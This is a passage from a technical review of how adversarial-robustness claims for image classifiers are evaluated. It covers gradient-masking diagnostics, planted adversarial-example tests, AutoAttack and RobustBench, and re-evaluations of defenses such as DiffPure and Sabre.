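Each symptom is evidence that the attack is flawed, but it is little evidence of whether the defense is good. In the cat example, PGD from the original image would fail at any budget, so trying larger budgets would expose the problem. Random search at the original budget would not expose it, because it would find no adversarial examples either. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing attacks image by image as well as on average, because a gradient attack can succeed more often overall and still miss examples that a weaker method finds.

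Designers of randomized defenses began to treat the absence of all five symptoms as proof that their gradients were sound, although Athalye and colleagues had warned that the list might not cover every case. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents a counterexample, Parametric Noise Injection, which adds noise inside a network and learns during training how much to add. Its designers had reported that it showed none of the symptoms.

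Popovic and colleagues trained image classifiers on 100 ImageNet classes with and without the noise and attacked them with a budget of 4/255. Under ten-step PGD, the noise appeared to raise accuracy from 50.9% to 60.6%. When they averaged each gradient over 25 random draws, the noisy model scored 44.5%, 6.4 points below the model without noise. The counterexample has one gap, because they relied on the designers' report that the checklist found no problems and do not describe rerunning it on their own ImageNet models.

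A yes-or-no checklist also doesn't show how severe the masking is. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree and proposes several metrics that take little compute, so that researchers could compare networks without designing an attack for each one.

### Automatic indicators of attack failure

Pintor and colleagues turned this kind of diagnosis into six indicators that a program can check. Some cover faults unrelated to masking, such as bugs in the attack.

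| What goes wrong | When the indicator fires | Suggested repair |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero or the computation returns an error | BPDA |
| Unstable loss | The loss differs by at least 10% on average at 100 random points very close to the image | EOT |
| Discarded success | The attack passes through an adversarial example but returns a point that isn't one | Return the best point found |
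| Unfinished search | The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the attack's total progress | More or longer steps |
| Failed transfer | The attack fools a stand-in model but not the defended one | Attack the complete defense |
| Failure without a budget | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | A different loss |

A programming error can make an attack discard its successes. PGD can find an input that the model misclassifies and then move on to one that it classifies correctly, and many programs kept only the last input. Pintor and colleagues found this error in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries. In the original attack on k-winners-take-all, it affected 23% of the images. Designers who tested their defenses with these libraries may have counted images as robust when the attack had succeeded on them.

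To test the indicators, Pintor and colleagues attacked seven defenses, using 100 images for each, and fixed the problems the indicators flagged in the attacks. Measured accuracy, which had ranged from 32% to 95%, fell to between 0% and 9%. The indicators flagged no problems in attacks on an undefended model (0% accuracy) or an adversarially trained one (48%).

The experiment shows that the indicators can diagnose known mistakes, but it gives no reliable estimate of how often they would miss new ones. Pintor and colleagues picked most of the defenses because earlier work had already exposed flaws in their evaluations, and they set the two numerical thresholds by looking at the same nine models. The best evidence that the indicators are useful more widely comes from Deep Neural Rejection, a detector that several of the same researchers had designed and that nobody had previously shown to be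 vulnerable. The indicators pointed to an unfinished search and a poor loss function, and the repaired attack lowered the detector's accuracy from 75% to 3%.

False alarms are harder to judge. When Pintor and colleagues ran AutoPGD on six other published defenses, the attack without a budget failed on two to ten of the ten images they checked for each model. They concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. These failures are a fair reason to try another loss, but the indicator tests a search far outside the budget. An attack might get stuck there and still work well within 8/255, and they did not follow up with a stronger attack that lowered the six defenses' scores.

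Pintor and colleagues warn that a stronger attack may exist even when no indicator fires. They compare their method to software testing, which can remove known faults but cannot show that a program has none.

### What the path of an attack reveals

Some researchers also look for clues in the whole path of an attack. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) trained three versions of a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 grayscale pictures of clothing. One had ordinary training, and two had adversarial training with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 on a 0-to-1 scale. For 3,000 correctly classified images per model, Durgule recorded the loss, gradient and predicted label at each of 20 PGD steps.

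The two adversarially trained models had similar loss curves, ending at 0.388 and 0.440, but against an attack with a budget of 0.2, one kept 8% accuracy and the other 68%. Durgule concludes that a smooth, low loss curve does not show how robust a model is.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because the loss curves come from attacks with a budget of 0.1. The two models have almost the same accuracy at that budget, 73% and 75%, so we would expect their curves to be similar. A fair test would compare the loss curves at 0.2 with the accuracies at 0.2.

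Durgule's more useful measurement is how closely the gradients at successive steps agreed, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Early in the attack, agreement averaged 0.758 for the model trained with the smaller budget and 0.198 for the one trained with the larger budget, although the second model was at least as robust at both budgets. An assessor should therefore not read steady gradients as a sign of strength or changeable ones as a sign of weakness. The result comes from one dataset and one small network, and Durgule measured the accuracies only with PGD.

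The models differed most clearly in the number of steps before the label changed. This is partly by construction, because the share of images that keep their label through all 20 steps is itself a measure of accuracy under attack.

### Planting a known adversarial example

Even with all of these diagnostics, nobody knows whether the attack missed anything. Carlini and colleagues had suggested running new attacks on deliberately broken models, which are known in advance to be vulnerable. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) developed this into a test tailored to the particular defense.

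They keep the defended network except for its last layer. For each test image, they take 999 random variants from inside the perturbation budget and one from a corner of it, where every color value has changed by the maximum allowed amount. They then train a new last layer to put the original and the 999 variants in one class and the corner variant in the other. If the new layer separates them perfectly, the corner variant is by construction an adversarial example for the original image. Otherwise, they skip the image.

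Next, they run the designers' own attack on the modified network. The test score is the share of images for which the attack finds an adversarial example. A competent attack should score close to 1, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95.

The test is useless if any attack can pass it, so they also check whether a random search passes. To make the test harder, they move the boundary between the two classes almost to the planted example, which leaves few other inputs that count as a success. They also rescale the new layer so that its outputs have the same range as the old ones, because very large or very small logits are a common reason attacks fail.

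For defenses with a detector, an attack must pass two versions of the test. In one, the attack has to find a planted example that the detector accepts. In the other, it has to find an input that the detector rejects. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one version but should fail the other.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defenses, using 512 CIFAR-10 images and about 2,500 GPU hours in total. For each defense, they had the original attack and a later one that had broken it. Eleven of the thirteen original attacks failed the test.

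Two of those eleven belonged to defenses that nobody had yet broken. The first was a training method by Sarkar and colleagues, whose original attack scored 0.04. The code had left part of the network in training mode, which changed the model's behavior during the attack. Zimmermann and colleagues fixed this and increased the PGD steps from 20 to 75. The score rose to 1.0, and the defense's accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%. The second was a detector by Yang and colleagues, whose original attack ignored the detector and scored 0.26 and 0.63 on the two versions of the test. An adaptive attack scored 0.99 and lowered accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

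These two cases are stronger evidence for the test than the other nine, because in both the test pointed to a fault before anyone had shown that the defense was weak.

| | Passed the test | Failed the test |
|---|---|---|
| Original attacks, all flawed | 2 | 11 |
| Later attacks, all of which broke the defense | 9 | 4 |

Two flawed attacks still passed the test. In one evaluation, the designers had aimed a working attack away from the model's predicted label instead of the correct one, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The modified network misclassifies no images, so the test could not reveal the flaw in the attack. For the other defense, random search succeeded on more than 75% of the images, and Zimmermann and colleagues could not make the test harder.

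The four later attacks that failed the test had still broken their defenses, so an attack with a failing score can still be useful. A failing score means that the attack is probably not the best available and that a stronger one might lower the defense's accuracy further.

The test caught 11 of 13 flawed evaluations, or 85%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval would run from 55% to 98% even if the thirteen were a random sample, which they were not. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest setting and making the test easier until the attack passes, then checking that random search does much worse. A designer who wants a pass can easily stop at a setting that is too lenient, so the test will probably catch a smaller share of flawed evaluations once designers start using it themselves.

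A planted example may also be easier to find than a natural one. The modified network has only two classes and a simple new last layer, and every image is certain to have an adversarial example. In the real defense, the remaining examples may lie in narrow regions that the attack reaches only from certain starting points or with a certain loss. A single planted example may also be harder to find than the many adversarial examples of a weak defense. Passing the test shows that the attack can search through most of the network, but not that it found every adversarial example in the original network.

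Later researchers used the test on *Ensemble everything everywhere*, a 2024 defense that makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions, takes predictions from several layers of the network, and combines them with a rule called CrossMax. The defense had done well against AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks. Its designers also showed that when they altered a blank image so that the model classified it as a cat, cat-like features appeared. Many robust models behave this way, so this result seemed to rule out masking.

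In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) ran the planted-example test with the original evaluation code and got a score of only 60%. They then built a stronger attack on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255.

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| PGD on a copy that averages predictions instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% |
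| The same attack with EOT | 27.5% |
| More steps, more random draws and a margin-type loss | 11.3% |

The largest drops came from removing CrossMax during the search and from the final round of tuning. All of these techniques were years old. The cat-like features were real, but they did not predict how the model would behave under a small, well-chosen change.

The attackers also made a mistake. Their first version ran several attacks in a row and measured each attack's changes from the previous attack's output instead of from the original image, so some changes were ten times larger than the defense allowed. Stanislav Fort, one of the defense's designers, found the bug. For the corrected PGD attack, Zhang and colleagues saved the altered images and used a separate program to check them against the original images and the original defense. An assessor can ask anyone who claims a break to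 do the same, since checking a saved adversarial example takes far less work than finding one.

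## Standard attack suites and leaderboards

Many of the evaluations described above failed because the designers chose a poor step size, too few steps or an unsuitable loss. A standard attack suite removes those choices. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings so that anyone can give any image classifier the same test.

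### The four attacks in AutoAttack

The first two attacks use AutoPGD (APGD), which sets its own step size. The user chooses only the number of steps, which AutoAttack fixes at 100. The first step has size 2ε, enough to cross the whole permitted range. APGD then decides at certain checkpoints whether to halve the step. Checkpoint j comes after a share pⱼ of the steps:

p₀ = 0, p₁ = 0.22, pⱼ₊₁ = pⱼ + max(pⱼ − pⱼ₋₁ − 0.03, 0.06)

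For 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The intervals are long at first so that the attack can explore, then shorten so that it can refine what it has found.

At each checkpoint, APGD halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if it left the step size unchanged at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since. At least 17 of the first 22 steps must raise the loss for APGD to keep its initial step size at the first checkpoint. After halving, it returns to the point with the highest loss so far. With a budget of 8 levels, the step size starts at 16 levels and could shrink to a sixteenth of a level by the end. Each move combines three-quarters of the new step with a quarter of the previous move as momentum.

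AutoAttack runs APGD first with the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can round to zero, and then with a loss that avoids this problem, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − max over j ≠ y of z_j) / (z_π1 − z_π3)

Here z_π1 and z_π3 are the largest and third-largest logits, and the numerator is the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit. Multiplying every logit by the same positive number scales the numerator and denominator equally, so the ratio stays the same. If the logits for cat, truck and dog are 200, 0 and −50, and cat is the correct class, the DLR loss is −200/250, or −0.8. Dividing all three by 100 gives 2, 0 and −0.5, and the loss is still −0.8. A designer therefore can't prevent an attack that uses this loss from finding adversarial examples by inflating the logits.

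The suite uses a targeted form of DLR, which tries to push the image into each of nine wrong classes in turn. If t is the target class, then

Targeted-DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − z_t) / (z_π1 − (z_π3 + z_π4)/2)

The denominator has to change because the original ratio would be stuck at −1 whenever the target was the third-ranked class.

The choice of loss affected attack strength more than the step-size rule did. Croce and Hein found that the best fixed-step version of PGD with cross-entropy loss left 43 models with an average accuracy of 54.8%. APGD, which adapts its step size, lowered this to 54.0% with the same loss and to 48.5% with the DLR loss.

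The third attack, Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB), looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label and succeeds if that change fits within the budget. It treats the border between the correct class and a target class as approximately flat, moves toward it, and repeats. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random changes, keeps those that help, and stops after 5,000 queries.

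AutoAttack runs the four in sequence, giving each attack only the images that survived the previous ones. An image counts as robust only if all four fail on it. The table shows the accuracy left by each attack on four CIFAR-10 models. One of the models is k-winners-take-all, the defense whose output can jump after a tiny change to the image.

| Model | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
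|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.3% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| A 2020 defense by Pang and colleagues | 93.5% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

Three of the four attacks fail badly on at least one of these models. Targeted DLR was the most reliable in the full study, never falling more than 12 points behind the best single attack. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, matched or beat the other attacks on all nine models trained on handwritten digits, including the adversarially trained one. Gradient attacks can therefore miss adversarial examples even on a model that wasn't designed to mask gradients.

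### RobustBench's rules and standings

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as the most widely used standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness, but notes that it lacks non-robust models for comparison. For ℓ∞ attacks, RobustBench uses a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

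The leaderboard excludes defenses that its designers consider impossible to test reliably with a standard procedure.

| Excluded | Reason |
|---|---|
| Models whose gradients are zero, for instance because they round their inputs | Gradient attacks fail, and gradient-free attacks are weaker |
| Models with a random component | Labels can change between runs, and averaging gradients may not be enough |
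| Models that run an optimization loop while classifying | Computing gradients through the loop is difficult or very expensive |

The second rule excludes diffusion purification, which adds noise to an image and removes it with a generative model. The third excludes many defenses that adapt at test time by adjusting the image or the model before making a prediction. Croce and colleagues say that evaluators usually have to attack such defenses with combinations of hand-crafted losses. Anyone can still run AutoAttack on an excluded defense and publish the number, but RobustBench's record of reliable scores is little evidence that this number is reliable.

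To join the leaderboard, designers must publish a paper and share the trained model, and the organizers then run AutoAttack themselves. They may temporarily list a designer's own AutoAttack score, marked as unverified. If someone finds a stronger attack on an entry, a separate column shows the lowest accuracy any evaluation has reached. In a 2021 snapshot, the top three CIFAR-10 entries scored 66.58%, 65.88% and 64.64% under AutoAttack, and other evaluations had lowered these figures by only 0.02, 0.01 and 0.06 percentage points.

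AutoAttack also prints a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. Croce and colleagues added this warning because of the k-winners-take-all defense, where Square Attack lowered accuracy by more than ten points after the other attacks. They reran Square Attack with 30 random starts instead of one, and the model's accuracy fell from 18.5% to 7.4%. In 2021 this model was the only flagged entry.

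*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) lists a model by Bartoldson and colleagues as first on CIFAR-10 and one by Xu and colleagues as first on ImageNet. Wang measured their robust accuracies at 74.1% and 58.3% with a shortened test, and estimates that this test gives results about half a point above the leaderboard's. The official scores would then be near 73.6% and 57.8%, although both could differ by more than a point because Wang tested on samples of images. By these estimates, the best CIFAR-10 score had risen by about seven points since 2021.

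### When the suite pursues the wrong goal

AutoAttack looks for inputs on which some other class scores higher than the correct class. This works only if predicting any other class is a mistake. In *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied a defense for which predicting another class is not always a mistake.

The defense gives each real class a paired dummy class, so a ten-class model has twenty outputs. The model learns to put adversarial images of a cat in the "dummy cat" class. In use, the defense translates "dummy cat" back to "cat", so an attack that moves a cat image into that class doesn't change the final label.

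Suppose an altered cat picture has scores of 3 for cat, 4 for dummy cat and 1 for truck. The usual attack loss compares cat with its strongest rival, dummy cat, and finds that the correct class has lost by 1. The defense still answers "cat". A real success requires another class to beat both members of the pair:

max(z_y, z_{y+K}) − max over i ∉ {y, y+K} of z_i < 0

K is the number of real classes. In the example, the left side is 4 − 1 = 3, so the attack is still far from succeeding. Raising the dummy score further would only move it farther away.

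Yu and colleagues attacked the two scores together, giving more weight to whichever was higher. They tested three versions of the defense on CIFAR-10, each built on a different form of adversarial training.

| Base training method | AutoAttack | DAWA, 100 steps | DAWA, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 58.6% | 32.0% | 29.5% |
| MART | 50.2% | 40.7% | 39.8% |
| Consistency-AT | 57.2% | 34.0% | 31.3% |

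Against the first version, DAWA needed only three steps to beat AutoAttack's final result. More computation would therefore have been a poor fix for AutoAttack's failure, because its searches were going in the wrong direction. On CIFAR-100, AutoAttack overstated accuracy by 10 to 15 points. One chart in the paper gives 56.8% and 26.4% for the first version instead of 58.6% and 29.5%, but the gap is about the same size.

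The Square Attack warning offers little protection here because it compares AutoAttack's component attacks with one another. According to Yu and colleagues, these attacks all share the same unsuitable objective, so they can produce similar accuracy estimates that are far too high.

AutoAttack did even worse on *Ensemble everything everywhere*, the defense that Zhang and colleagues broke, overstating its accuracy by about 50 points. Both defenses change how the model turns its internal scores into an answer.

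### Shortcuts

A full AutoAttack run on a large model takes a lot of compute, so some researchers shorten it. Wang left out FAB because it rarely beat the other attacks on the models in question. Wang also cut the number of steps from 100 to 40 and used only a quarter of the CIFAR test images.

FAB usually contributes little, but the amount depends on the model. For one CIFAR-10 model that Croce and Hein tested, accuracy was 31.2% under FAB, 33.6% under the strongest of the other three attacks, and 29.4% under all four combined. Without FAB, the reported accuracy could have been up to 4.2 points higher.

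Using a quarter of the images makes the score less precise but does not bias it. With 2,500 images and an accuracy of 74%, the 95% margin of error is about plus or minus 1.7 points. Leading entries on RobustBench can differ by less than that.

Wang argues that the half-point overstatement does not affect comparisons because every model went through the same test. That holds only if the shortcuts weaken the attack equally for every model. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked 42 pretrained image models with PGD, first with 10 steps and then with 200 at the same ε, and found that the effect of the extra steps varied widely. The share of originally correct images that survived the attack fell from 60.1% to 8.4% for ViT-B/16, but by only 2.0 points for DINO ViT-S/16.

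Survival under the short attack was essentially uncorrelated with how much accuracy a model lost under the long one (rank correlation −0.006). Huang and colleagues found a much better predictor in the records of the short attack. They measured how much further ten-step PGD lowered the correct class's lead than a single step did, and divided this by the drop that the original gradient predicted. The median of this ratio had a rank correlation of 0.811 with the later loss of accuracy. If ten steps lower the correct class's lead much further than one step does, the model will probably lose more accuracy when the attack is extended to 200 steps.

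This could help evaluators who have the compute for only a few long tests. The 10-step attacks took 2.15 GPU-hours and the 200-step attacks took 41.03. Seventeen models lost at least 20 points under the longer attack. The 11 models with the highest ratios were all among those 17, while ranking by survival found five, about as many as a random choice. The models had ordinary pretraining rather than adversarial training, and the attack was PGD rather than AutoAttack, so the large drops do not estimate the error in RobustBench scores. They do refute the general argument that equal settings make a comparison fair.

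Another problem with Wang's comparison is that the test was meant to assess a new defense. The defense replaces a model's last stage with one that compares each image to class averages, which depend partly on the other images in the batch. Wang acknowledges that an early version, which relied on the batch alone, appeared robust only because of gradient masking. The final version adds stable averages from the training data, and it raised the top CIFAR-10 model's measured accuracy from 74.1% to 76.4%.

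Wang created adversarial examples for the gradient attacks on this final version using two stand-in models, then tried them on the real defense. Only Square Attack searched the defense directly. The gradient attacks on the original models could use those models' own gradients, so a gain of two points could come from a harder search rather than a more robust model. A gradient attack on the complete defense, with the full number of steps, would be a better test.

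### Beyond one budget and one norm

Even a complete AutoAttack run measures robust accuracy at only one perturbation size, and the ranking of two defenses can reverse at another. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates the whole curve of accuracy against perturbation size.

They use minimum-norm attacks, which, like FAB, look for the smallest harmful change to each image. If d(x) is the size of the smallest such change found for image x, then

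measured robust accuracy at ε = the share of images with d(x) > ε

A single set of attacks gives a score for every ε. For each norm, Scionis and colleagues built a set by repeatedly giving more computation to whichever attack improved the results most per query. They chose the sets using 17 models and checked them on 13 others.

In a ranking of 20 CIFAR-10 defenses under AutoAttack, 17 moved by at least five places as the ℓ2 budget varied. Changing the norm had an even larger effect. The model with the best ℓ∞ curve kept 66.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at the usual ℓ∞ budget, but only 9.1% at an ℓ1 budget of 12, which limits the sum of all the changes. An assessor who expects attackers to make large changes to a few pixels would learn very little from the model's position on the ℓ∞ leaderboard.

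Their results are also a check on AutoAttack. Across all 30 models, the largest team of attacks never lowered the ℓ∞ score at the usual budget to more than half a point below AutoAttack's, and on average AutoAttack was slightly stronger. The agreement is not fully independent, because the team includes a modified version of APGD. For ℓ2 attacks, the two methods agreed to within 0.1 points on the four CIFAR-10 models trained only against ℓ2 changes. They differed more on models trained for another norm. One ImageNet model trained against ℓ∞ changes scored 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the new attacks. AutoAttack thus seems most accurate for the kind of attack a model was designed to resist.

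Scionis and colleagues suggest a way to save computation when comparing a new defense with an established one. If a cheap attack puts the new defense's curve below the curve that the full attack gives for the old one, they reject the new defense, because more queries could only lower its curve. This test correctly predicts which defense would score higher under the full attack. It doesn't prove their claim about which defense is more robust, because the old defense's curve is also only an upper bound on its robustness, and a better attack might lower it.

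They also acknowledge that all their attacks rely on gradients, so the method does not fairly test defenses that mask gradients. Its measure of how close an attack comes to the worst case has the same limit, because it compares each attack only with the best results from the same pool of gradient-based attacks.

### Comparable scores or tailored attacks

Tramèr and colleagues, writing before AI agents could draft attacks, concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen defenses they broke. The dummy-class defense supports their view. DAWA's change to the loss takes only a few lines, but somebody first had to notice that the defense maps the correct class's dummy back to the correct class.

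The case for automation is mainly practical. The result of a tailored attack depends on the attacker's skill and patience, so two such results are hard to compare. A defense that keeps 40% accuracy after experts attack it for a month may be stronger than one that keeps 50% after its own designers attack it for an afternoon. Tailored attacks are also scarce. An earlier site, RobustML, relied entirely on outside researchers for evaluations, and Croce and colleagues report that they submitted too few to give a useful picture of the field. AutoAttack gives every entry at least one reasonably strong test.

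Croce and Hein proposed the suite as the minimum test for a new defense, not as the ultimate attack. On that reading, they disagree little with Tramèr and colleagues. Problems arise when designers or reviewers treat the minimum test as sufficient.

Designers can also end up optimizing for a well-known fixed test without intending to cheat. Suppose a team trains 20 versions of a defense, all with a true robust accuracy of 50%, and AutoAttack's error varies between versions with a standard deviation of one point. If the team publishes the version with the best score, that score will on average be almost two points higher than a typical version's. A small improvement over the previous leader may come entirely from this selection. Yu and colleagues describe dummy-class defenses as strategically exploiting the suite's weaknesses, but their experiments show only that the suite failed, not that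 the designers intended to exploit it.

RobustBench's organizers invite adaptive attacks on its entries partly to discourage designers from tuning defenses to the standard attacks. But an empty "best known" column offers little reassurance unless an assessor can find out whether anyone tried an adaptive attack. Designers can reduce the tuning problem by choosing the final version of a defense with one set of attacks and reporting its score under another.

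The weight a good AutoAttack score deserves therefore depends on the defense. For a deterministic classifier with usable gradients and an ordinary set of outputs, a full run makes it unlikely that the score is inflated by a saturated softmax, a badly chosen step size or an attack that stopped far too early. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the best available checks have usually changed such scores by less than a point. For defenses that change how the model produces its answer, tailored attacks have lowered the score by 10 to 50 points. An assessor should ask the designers of such a defense for an attack on the label it finally returns, and should treat the AutoAttack score only as an upper bound on robustness until they provide one.

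## Robustness as reported by authors and as measured by others

An assessor who reads a paper about a new defense usually has only the designers' own robustness figure. Comparing such figures with an outsider's tests of the same models under the same threat models helps show how reliable they are. Croce and Hein published a large set of these comparisons in 2020, when they introduced the AutoAttack suite and ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Where they could not get the designers' trained model, they trained one with the designers' code.

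### The AutoAttack pairs

Of the 49 models without a random component, 48 scored lower under AutoAttack than in the original paper. Thirteen fell by more than ten percentage points, and eight of those fell by more than 30. All nine results for randomized defenses also fell, seven of them by more than ten points. Those nine results come from only three papers, so they are weak evidence about randomized defenses in general.

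Most of the drops were small. For the 46 deterministic models in the study's main table, the median drop was 3.9 points and the mean was 9.8. Eleven models fell by between 11.5 and 64 points, and none of the others fell by more than 9.2. Subtracting ten points from every reported figure would therefore be too harsh on 35 of the models and too lenient on the other eleven, by as much as 54 points.

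The table lists some of the models by designer. All are CIFAR-10 models with a budget of 8/255, except the last, which classifies handwritten digits with a budget of 0.3.

| Designers | Reported | AutoAttack | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | 52.8% | 52.8% | 0.0 |
| Alayrac and colleagues | 56.3% | 56.0% | −0.3 |
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.0% | 44.0% | −3.0 |
| Rice and colleagues | 58.0% | 53.4% | −4.6 |
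| Yang and colleagues (randomized) | 52.8% | 26.3% | −26.5 |
| Grathwohl and colleagues (randomized) | 47.6% | 9.9% | −37.7 |
| Wang and Zhang | 66.9% | 26.9% | −40.0 |
| Taghanaki and colleagues | 64.3% | 0.0% | −64.3 |

The most robust models used some form of adversarial training. The models that fell furthest below their reported robustness tended to have both high reported robustness and high accuracy on unaltered images. Croce and Hein's main table has 28 deterministic CIFAR-10 models tested against ℓ∞ changes. The seven with the highest ordinary accuracy, all about 90% or more, fell by 15 to 40 points, while only three of the other 21 fell by more than ten. This pattern comes from one sample from 2020, and later models may not follow it.

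For seven of the 11 models with large drops, APGD with the cross-entropy loss left about as much accuracy as the designers had reported, or more, but the targeted DLR loss removed most of it. Many of these designers had probably searched hard enough, but with a loss that did not work on their models. The errors also changed the rankings. Seven CIFAR-10 models with higher reported robust accuracy than the model of Mądry and colleagues scored below it under AutoAttack.

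AutoAttack nearly reproduced some designers' figures. Qin and colleagues had used a variant of PGD with 200 steps and 180 restarts, which takes much more computation than AutoAttack, and the two results differ by 0.03 points. For one digit classifier, both attacks can be checked against a verified lower bound of 93.3% on robust accuracy. Its designers reported 96.4%, and accuracy under AutoAttack was 94.0%. The designers' attack had therefore overstated robust accuracy by at least 2.4 points, and AutoAttack by at most 0.7.

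### Diffusion purification

Purification defenses clean an image before an ordinary classifier labels it. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, proposed one called DiffPure. It relies on a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise in many small steps. DiffPure first adds noise to the input x,

x′ = √α · x + √(1 − α) · noise

and then uses the diffusion model to remove it. On CIFAR-10, α is about 0.9, so the noise has a standard deviation of roughly 41 levels, while the attacker can change each value by at most 8. The idea is that the noise drowns out the attacker's change and the diffusion model restores a natural picture. Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise never moves the distributions of clean and altered images further apart, but the proof says nothing about accuracy.

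They reported 70.6% accuracy under AutoAttack on 512 images. The best adversarially trained model of the same design, trained without extra data, had 65.2%.

Attackers have difficulty computing the gradient because purification runs the diffusion network about 100 times in a row, and storing every intermediate result takes too much memory. Researchers have tried four ways around this problem.

| Test of DiffPure | How the attack gets its gradient | Accuracy left |
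|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, BPDA with EOT | Pretends that purification leaves the image unchanged | 81.4% |
| Lee and Kim (2023), PGD with EOT | Adjoint method | 74.4% |
| Nie and colleagues, AutoAttack | Adjoint method | 70.6% |
| Lee and Kim, AutoAttack | Shorter purification process | 63.6% |
| Lee and Kim, PGD with EOT | Shorter purification process | 46.8% |
| Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), PGD with EOT | Exact gradient | 45.8% |

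BPDA works well when a purifier changes the image little, as with blurring and JPEG compression. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) shows that diffusion purifiers noticeably change even clean images, so BPDA's approximation fails. The adjoint method recovers the gradient by solving a second equation instead of storing the intermediate images. It is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver's.

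In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim replaced the adjoint method with gradients from a purification process that removes the same noise in fewer steps. This lowered DiffPure's accuracy under PGD by 27.5 points. Better gradients also lowered the accuracy of two other purifiers, GDMP from 75.6% to 24.1% and DISCO from 47.2% to 0%. Another defense, SODEF, scored 49.3%, below the 53.7% that its underlying classifier scored alone.

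In *ADBM*, Li and colleagues computed exact gradients by storing only some intermediate results and recalculating the rest. Doubling the number of steps or random draws changed the result by less than half a point. They list Lee and Kim's result as 51.1%, but Lee and Kim's own table has 46.8%, so the improvement over Lee and Kim is closer to one point than five. By either measurement, DiffPure went from about five points above the adversarially trained model to almost 20 below it.

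One of Nie and colleagues' own experiments could have raised suspicion. Accuracy fell from 70.6% to 39.9% when they used a denoising process without randomness, and they took this to mean that randomness strengthens the defense. But randomness also makes gradients harder to estimate. Using exact gradients, Li and colleagues measured 45.8% accuracy with randomness and 41.2% for a similar process without it, so most of the 31-point advantage had come from a weak attack. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) concludes that these purifiers mainly hide the effective directions of attack and do little to remove the attacker's changes. According to *DiffAttack* (2023), purifiers that add noise over fewer steps are easier to attack, partly because their gradients are easier to compute.

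Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, also blame inaccurate gradients, but they add that earlier tests purified each adversarial example only once. An attacker may be able to submit the same image repeatedly until the random noise happens to favor the attack. If the image fools the defense with probability q on each attempt, then

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

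An image with a 20% chance of fooling a defense on each attempt has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) raise the same concern about resubmission in *DiffHammer*. They also argue that averaging gradients over many random draws can weaken an attack. If the gradients from half the draws favor a brighter pixel and those from the other half favor a darker one, they cancel out. Their attack therefore concentrates on the draws that are easiest to exploit.

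*TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% accuracy for a version of DiffPure under one of the attacks from *DiffBreak*. That attack makes smooth, low-frequency changes and limits them by how similar the images look, not by an ℓ∞ budget. Because this is a different threat model, the 0% doesn't correct the 46% in the way that the 46% corrected the earlier 71%. *TARO* also presents a new purifier that kept substantially more accuracy under this attack, but that result again comes from the defense's own designers.

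### Sabre

Sabre filters an input before passing it to an adversarially trained classifier. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, accepted it for 2024. Its designers claimed it cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11%.

Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, pointed out that some of the figures published for the Sabre defense could not measure robustness. One was an accuracy of about 93% against an attacker allowed to change each pixel by up to 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale, which is enough to turn every image solid gray. On speech recordings, Sabre's accuracy was 83.6% without an attack and 95.7% under 20 steps of PGD. Sabre's designers replied that it filters noisier inputs more strongly, which could raise accuracy under attack. They accepted the argument about gray images in theory but said that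 no particular attack was guaranteed to find such a change. In saying so, they conceded that the 93% figure reflected the attacks they ran and not the worst case.

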